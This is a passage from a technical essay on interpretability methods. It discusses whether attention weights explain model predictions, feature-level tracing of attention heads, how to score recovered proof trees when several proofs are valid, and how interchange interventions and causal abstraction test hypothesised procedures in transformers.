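Individual heads are hard to interpret because most of them do several things. Oskin divided the attention that did not go to sinks into categories such as "the previous token" and "an earlier occurrence of the current token". For the median head, the largest category accounted for only 23% of that attention. A label such as "copying head" may therefore describe only a small part of what the head does.

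### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disputed in 2019 whether a model's answer depends on the words it attends to. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied systems that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. A single attention layer averaged the states, and an output layer turned the average into an answer.

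They ran three tests:

- **Comparison with gradients.** A gradient measures how strongly a small change to a word would affect the output. Its rank correlation with the attention weights averaged about 0.44 on film reviews, and between 0.07 and 0.21 on newsgroup posts.
- **Shuffling.** They randomly reassigned the weights among the words while keeping the states fixed. For one negative review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.
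- **Adversarial weights.** They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that were almost completely different. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. When hospital notes indicated that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words determined the diagnosis.

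Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Another of their results suggests that this is partly because the encoder mixes information between words. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.67 on the reviews and to between 0.75 and 0.79 on the newsgroup posts.

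Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from its states, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any working model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They then tested how useful the weights are. The table gives F1 scores for the original LSTM and for a simpler network that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from elsewhere.

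| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

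On some tasks the LSTM did almost as well with equal weights, so shuffling the weights unsurprisingly made little difference there. On two news tasks the gap was less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both from their later tests.

The adversary in the last column is a complete model, trained to match the original LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. Its weights helped the simple network much less than the original LSTM's did on three of the four tasks. The diabetes comparison is not quite fair, because the adversary scored only 0.690 there. The film reviews are better evidence, because the adversary scored 0.905, as well as the original, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

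So ordinary training does produce weights that pick out informative words. But the film-review adversary also supports the opposing view, since it classifies reviews as well as the original model while attending to different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this should worry anyone who uses attention to find the only true explanation of a prediction.

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Resembling a human solution is enough to make a tree plausible. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on heads.

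### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

An LSTM moves information between words before its attention layer, so many of its states contain the gist of the text, and it may not matter much which ones the layer averages. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so shuffling every attention map would destroy most of the computation. Shuffling the map of one head in a middle layer might still do no harm, because by then many positions hold overlapping information and other heads can compensate. The 2019 figures therefore don't apply to transformers, but a transformer's attention weights can still be weak evidence of what it computes.

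Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights in a transformer can generally produce exactly the same output if the input has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries. The smallest example has three tokens whose value vectors are single numbers, such as 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 1, although the middle token gets the least weight in the first case and the most in the second.

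A GPT-2 head has value vectors with 64 entries, so the proof covers inputs of at least 66 tokens. It doesn't apply to Hou and colleagues' lists of 16 numbers, but long logic puzzles easily exceed that length. Later layers receive only the head's output, so if two sets of weights give the same output, the difference between them can't affect the answer. This holds even though, as Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out, the model computed only one of those sets.

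The strength of attention weights as evidence also depends on the number of possible answers. In the 2019 experiments, the average film review had 179 tokens, and their weights all fed into one yes-or-no prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that this allows many other sets of weights to give the same prediction, and that shuffling the weights had a larger effect on questions about news articles, which have many possible answers. By the same reasoning, attention is probably weaker evidence on true-or-false logic puzzles than on a task whose answer is one of 512 numbers.

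*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses attention as one part of an explanation. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight. The product roughly estimates how much the score would fall without the link. The method keeps only positive gradients, so it ignores links that lower the answer's score. It would also miss the zero-weight links that Saparov and colleagues looked for, because their product is also zero.

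*Order in the Court* (2021) credits Bastings and Filippova with asking why attention should be used as an explanation when other methods measure the importance of input words directly. Those methods may be enough for explaining how a model classifies a review. But recovering a reasoning tree also requires knowing the route that information took and the layers in which it moved, which a ranking of input words doesn't show.

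### Why a head attends where it does

Even if the fact about Erin reached the end of the rule and the answer depends on it, the attention map doesn't show what the model did with the fact, because much of that processing happens in the feed-forward blocks. If a position receives a 5 and a 7, one model could add them and another could pick the larger, with identical attention maps. To tell these models apart, a researcher has to look for the 12 or the 7 in the residual stream after the feed-forward block, and then patch that value.

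A map also doesn't show why a head chose a particular position. Anthropic researchers developed a method for finding out, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They first break down the residual stream into features, which are directions that tend to be active on one recognisable kind of content, such as the names of aunts and uncles. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding, the attention score before the softmax is then

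$$\text{score} = \sum_{s,t} \alpha_s\, \beta_t \left(u_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_t\right) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_t$ are the strengths of feature $s$ at the attending position and feature $t$ at the attended position, and $u_s$ and $u_t$ are the features' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the researchers can list the pairs that made the head attend to that position.

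In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. Knowing that the last position attended to option B explains little, because it doesn't show why the model attended to B rather than another option. The researchers found that the relevant heads were responding to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. When they weakened the feature there and strengthened it on another option, the model's answer changed. The heads were therefore using the result of an earlier computation, which the researchers could not fully trace.

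In an example closer to a reasoning tree, Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and answered "yes". The researchers found no clear evidence that it computed the sum before comparing it with 23, which is the obvious procedure. Certain heads attended from 23 to the 5, driven by a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5. When the question had a 6 instead of the 5, a different set of heads attended more strongly to the second number, and the model answered "no". Someone who saw only a link from 23 to the second number could easily mistake it for a step of addition. If they also averaged over all the heads, a correct sum and an incorrect one might look the same.

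The researchers tested these heads on a similar question, whether bananas are yellow. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only where the heads compute their queries. Attention shifted from one set of heads to the other, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no".

The method explains each score separately, but the weights depend on how the scores compare, so researchers still have to inspect the scores by hand to learn why a head ignored some other position. Another difficulty is that heads compensate for one another. In one experiment, researchers had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed. The published examples are individual prompts, so they show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

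### What attention does establish

Attention maps are much better evidence of where information can travel than of what the model computes. Any effect of the fact "Erin is cold" on the answer must pass through a chain of attention links from that sentence's tokens to the last position. If a researcher blocks every such chain, the fact can't affect the answer.

The weights also limit how much a head can copy from each position. If no transformed vector is longer than 12.66, a position with a weight of 0.001 contributes a vector of length at most 0.013. This limit applies only to copying, since a low weight can itself carry information.

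Finally, the layer of a link limits what the link can explain. A head in layer 20 can copy only what a position held after layer 19, and it can't have contributed to a result that was complete before then. Suppose probing and patching show that the end of the rule already holds "Erin is rough" after layer 12. If the weight of 0.6 on "Erin is cold" comes from layer 20, it came too late to produce that conclusion. A weight from layer 10 is a good candidate, and a researcher can test it by blocking the link in that layer and checking whether the conclusion still forms.

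## What counts as a match with the correct procedure

A recovered tree can agree with the correct procedure in some respects and differ in others, and many puzzles have more than one correct tree. Hou and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter in an appendix. The puzzle has 17 statements, and three of them prove that Erin is white:

1. Erin is cold.
2. If someone is cold then they are rough.
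3. If someone is rough then they are white.

One proof applies the two rules in turn, with "Erin is rough" as the intermediate conclusion. Another combines the rules into a new one, "If someone is cold then they are white", and applies it to Erin.

```
Rules in turn

height 2                Erin is white
                       /             \
height 1        Erin is rough         \
                 /         \           \
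height 0   statement 1  statement 2  statement 3

Rules joined first

height 2                Erin is white
                       /             \
height 1              /      cold people are white
                     /          /          \
height 0   statement 1  statement 2  statement 3
```

Both proofs are valid, and Hou and colleagues did not know which one LLaMA would use.

### One puzzle, several scores

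Suppose the experimenter takes the proof with the rules in turn as correct, but the model joins the rules first. Even if a probe recovers the model's tree perfectly, its score depends on the standard of match:

| Standard | Agreement between the two proofs |
|---|---|
| Right statements | 3 of 3 |
| Right heights, with conclusions as nodes | 5 of 5 |
| Right heights, with only the given statements as nodes | 0 of 3 |
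| Right edges, treating the two intermediate conclusions as the same node | 2 of 4 |
| Right edges, treating them as different nodes | 0 of 4 |

The score for the right statements can't separate the proofs, because both start from the same three.

The result for heights depends on how the researcher draws the tree. If conclusions are nodes, both proofs have three leaves, one intermediate conclusion and a root. Hou and colleagues use only the given statements as nodes and arrange them in a chain, so statements 1, 2 and 3 have heights 0, 1 and 2 in one proof but 2, 0 and 1 in the other. At best, a good height score shows that a probe can sort the statements by level in one drawing of the tree.

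Edges are more informative because they show which statements the model combines. If we treat the intermediate conclusions as the same node, both trees contain the edge from statement 2 to that node and the edge from that node to the answer. Precision and recall are both 2/4, so the edge F1 score is 0.5.

This score of 0.5 is the lowest that any tree of this shape can get. A tree that starts by combining statements 1 and 3, from which nothing follows, also scores 0.5. Edge F1 therefore gives a valid alternative proof the same score as an invalid one. Guessing at random among the three possible trees would score 0.67 on average.

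*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the Qwen3 study, leaves the rules out of its graphs. Erin's proof then becomes a chain from "cold" to "rough" to "white", with no place for a joined rule. The method also gives every node except the last its most probable outgoing edge before adding others. If the probe puts the three nodes in the right order, the edge from "rough" to "white" is automatically correct, and the only choice left is whether "cold" leads to "rough" or "white".

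The order in which a model combines statements across its layers can also distinguish the proofs. A model that applies the rules in turn should combine statements 1 and 2 before adding statement 3, while one that joins the rules should start with statements 2 and 3. But the researcher has to know which statements went into the intermediate conclusion, because a chart showing only that the useful statements become decodable before the answer would fit both proofs.

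Zhong and colleagues found that edges between neighbouring levels could be recovered from earlier layers than edges that skip levels. This fits a model that works through the proof step by step, but distant relations may just take more layers to represent. The order in which results appear can rule out some procedures, but it doesn't show that the model used an earlier result to compute a later one.

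### Dealing with several correct proofs

One remedy is to score the recovered tree against every valid proof and keep the best score. But the number of proofs grows quickly. If any two neighbours in a chain of statements can be combined first, three statements have 2 proofs, six have 42 and eleven have 16,796. The more proofs there are, the more likely a random tree is to resemble one of them. In Erin's puzzle, a random tree has a 2 in 3 chance of being valid, but only a 1 in 3 chance of matching one chosen proof. The baseline therefore has to use the same scoring rule.

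Another remedy is to choose tasks with a unique tree, as Hou and colleagues did by keeping only one-step proofs. The drawback was that their height classifier only had to distinguish facts from rules. Deeper tasks rarely have a unique tree, because two successive steps can usually be combined into one. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic problem, multiplying by 4 and adding 1, then multiplying by 7 and adding 1, gives the same result as multiplying by 28 and adding 8.

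Researchers can make it harder for a model to merge two steps into one, for example by making each step a random lookup table with 50 entries. Applying two tables to one value takes two lookups, while merging the tables takes a calculation for each of the 50 entries. A small model is then less likely to merge the steps, but researchers still have to check whether it has.

The most informative remedy is to test rival procedures where their predictions differ, as Li and colleagues did for permutations. In Erin's puzzle, this means finding the intermediate conclusion and changing it.

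### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. Write the supposed procedure as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. Look for a place in the network that might hold each variable.
3. Replace the contents of that place with its contents on another input, make the same replacement in the causal model, and compare the two outputs.

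An interchange intervention is a form of patching in which the procedure predicts the new output exactly. If the network's output matches that prediction for every possible replacement, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that stays correct under these interventions. Causal scrubbing, in contrast, mostly checks that the output stays the same when activations are replaced with others that have the same supposed meaning.

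Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes $x + y$ first and then adds $z$. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations thought to hold $x + y$ with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

This swap wouldn't detect a network that adds the last two numbers first. Replacing its intermediate sum would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the other input, the two procedures predict different outputs, 12 and 13. Across all pairs of inputs made of digits from 0 to 9, they predict the same output for only 6.7% of pairs, so a test with many pairs would easily distinguish them.

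The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the procedure agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of input pairs. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on input $b$ when location $L$ is set to the value it takes on input $s$. $C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the procedure's output on $b$ when variable $V$ is set to the value it takes on $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

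*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but scores only 81.25% on this measure. The procedure has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, making 32 swaps in total. The network's output differs from the procedure's on 6 of them, so it reaches the right answers without fully following the procedure.

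### Swapping Erin's intermediate conclusion

Suppose a researcher finds where a model stores its intermediate conclusion about Erin. The researcher replaces that conclusion with the one from a second prompt, which differs from the first in one statement, then asks the model whether Erin is white. As in ProofWriter, anything unproven counts as false.

| Statement in the second prompt | Answer if the model applies the rules in turn | Answer if it joins the rules first |
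|---|---|---|
| 1: Erin is young | false | true |
| 2: cold people are round | false | false |
| 3: rough people are kind | true | false |

When the model applies the rules in turn, its intermediate conclusion depends on statements 1 and 2. When it joins the rules first, the conclusion depends on statements 2 and 3. Changing statement 1 or 3 therefore distinguishes the two proofs, but changing statement 2 does not, because both intermediate conclusions depend on it.

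The accuracy depends on the choice of pairs. If the model joins the rules and the researcher tests for the rules-in-turn proof, the accuracy is 1/3 with equal numbers of all three swaps, but 100% if every swap changes statement 2. A location that has no effect on the answer would also score 1/3, because the answer would always stay "true", as the rules-in-turn proof predicts for statement 3. To deal with such locations, Geiger and colleagues distinguish "impactful" pairs, for which the procedure predicts a different output after the swap.

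The method was applied to BERT on a language task with a known tree. The model had to decide how two sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" relate logically. Each node in the tree compares a phrase in one sentence with the matching phrase in the other. BERT was 88% accurate, compared with 46% for an LSTM.

They sampled 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly and, for each node and candidate location, tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs. Then they looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap agreed with the tree. BERT had a sizeable subset for almost every node, while the LSTM's subsets were much smaller. A probe could decode the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few. This is good evidence that the intervention is more selective than the probe.

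This result is weaker evidence that BERT follows the whole tree. Geiger and colleagues tested each node separately and chose each subset after seeing the results. They required only one pair in each subset whose swap should change the output, so many of the agreements could come from swaps that should change nothing.

Liang and Pan also performed an interchange intervention when they swapped an intermediate result in two-hop arithmetic. Because they replaced one specific number with another, their experiment supports a stronger conclusion than removing the result would have.

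These experiments rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several for patching, including that the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways and that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. In Erin's case, the model might ignore "Erin is rough" in ordinary runs but respond when the inserted state conflicts with the rest of the prompt.

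*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that interchange interventions are a special case of setting a variable to any value, because they use only values that arise from real inputs. This avoids some unnatural states, but we can't tell from even a perfect score how the network would respond to values that no input produces.

### When the value is spread over many neurons

A network may store an intermediate conclusion across many neurons, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) rotates the hidden state before the swap and rotates it back afterward.

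Suppose two neurons store one value as their sum and another as their difference. They hold (3, 1) on one input and (0, 2) on another. Swapping only the first neuron would give (0, 1), which changes both the sum and the difference. To swap only the sum, the researcher keeps the first input's difference of 2 and takes the second input's sum of 2, which gives (2, 0).

In practice, researchers don't know the right rotation, so they train one to make the swaps come out as predicted. This makes the test easier to pass, because the rotation is chosen to give high accuracy. How much easier depends on what kinds of map the researcher allows.

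### Several explanations of one network

Incompatible procedures can pass the test even without a trained map. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler operations compute this, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

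Researchers tried two candidate procedures on a network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each procedure. They also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own. They found 85 of these parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per part.

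The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

Many of these explanations place the same procedure in different neurons, so not all of them matter for recovering a tree. The more serious result is that two different procedures passed. But the exclusive-or function has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a wrong procedure has few chances to fail. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Erin's two proofs also imply different results for some swaps, so a good test can distinguish them.

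Méloux and colleagues suggest that for some purposes an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it predicts and controls the network. That is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's answers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model derived "Erin is rough" still has to choose between the proofs. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because one valid explanation may have only one node fewer than another.

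### Maps that do the reasoning themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if the map between hidden states and variables can be any reversible function. Any procedure for a task then passes on any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct
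- every layer has states that lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order

In Erin's puzzle, if a hidden state still identifies the whole prompt, a complicated enough map can compute "Erin is rough" from it, even if the model never does. After the swap, the map can select a hidden state that makes the model give the predicted answer. The map has then done the reasoning that the researcher attributes to the model.

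Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their language task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next name should be "Juana". The hypothesized procedure stores the order in which the names appear. With complicated maps, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they couldn't do the task.

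Linear maps, which include rotations, gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only after full training. The complicated maps were nearly perfect from the start, but they failed when the test used names absent from their training data.

This suggests restricting the map, trying it on an untrained model, and testing it on new content. None of these precautions is sufficient alone. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also learn part of the task. They can also miss a conclusion that the network stores in a non-linear form.

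*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that whether a network implements a procedure depends on which kinds of map we allow between them. One example is a circuit that receives two pairs of symbols and returns true if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious procedure checks each pair and then compares the results. The circuit instead checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four symbols.

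The circuit never stores whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from the result for the first pair and the final answer, because the second pair matches exactly when those two are equal. A reversible map can therefore redescribe this circuit as the obvious procedure. Similarly, a map with access to a model's answer may reconstruct an intermediate conclusion that the model never used to reach that answer. In a trained network on a similar task, a rotation was reportedly enough to find the obvious procedure, which is more convincing because a rotation can add much less computation of its own.

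### The cases compared

A task with only one solution path can still allow several procedures for finding it, so the third column of the table is about the procedure. The last column gives the strongest claim the evidence supports.

| Case | What the researchers read | Unique tree or procedure? | Baseline | Causal test | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parse trees | attention maps | one annotated tree | linking neighbours; word vectors alone | none | much of the tree is decodable |
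| GPT-2, k-th smallest number | last token's attention, averaged over heads | no, it could rank the numbers | untrained model | removing heads that focus on size | the answer and, for small k, the k smallest numbers are decodable |
| LLaMA, logic puzzles | attention from question to statements | yes, for one-step proofs | untrained model, with different processing | none on the tree | useful facts and useful rules are distinguishable |
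| Qwen3, proof graphs | hidden states | no | missing puzzle text, word counts, shuffled labels | steering, without a random control | the order of the statements is decodable |
| Llama 3.1 and others, written deductions | outputs of individual heads | no, the order of steps can vary | random heads | patching and zeroing heads | a few heads carry the choice of premise and rule |
| Small transformer, paths in trees | attention and hidden states | one path, several procedures | random guessing | causal scrubbing; patching register tokens | the model climbs from the goal on short paths |
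| Small transformer, graph search | effect of each attention weight | no | untrained and less fully trained models | changing each weight | the model merges paths on most inputs, perhaps alongside a shortcut |
| Small transformer, two-hop arithmetic | hidden states and attention | no, the steps can merge | random guessing | blocking links; swapping the intermediate result | the model computes the intermediate result and uses it |
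| GPT-2, sums in a fixed order | accuracy and hidden states | no, it could add signed numbers | model trained on varied orders | changing numbers with and without changing the result | later steps use the intermediate results |
| Pythia and GPT-2, permutations | hidden states and attention | no | four rival procedures | patching longer and longer prefixes | the model probably combines blocks of moves |
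| Small transformers, brackets | attention to the top of the stack | no | blocking a random link | blocking the link to the top of the stack | some models use this link, but a correct model doesn't need it |
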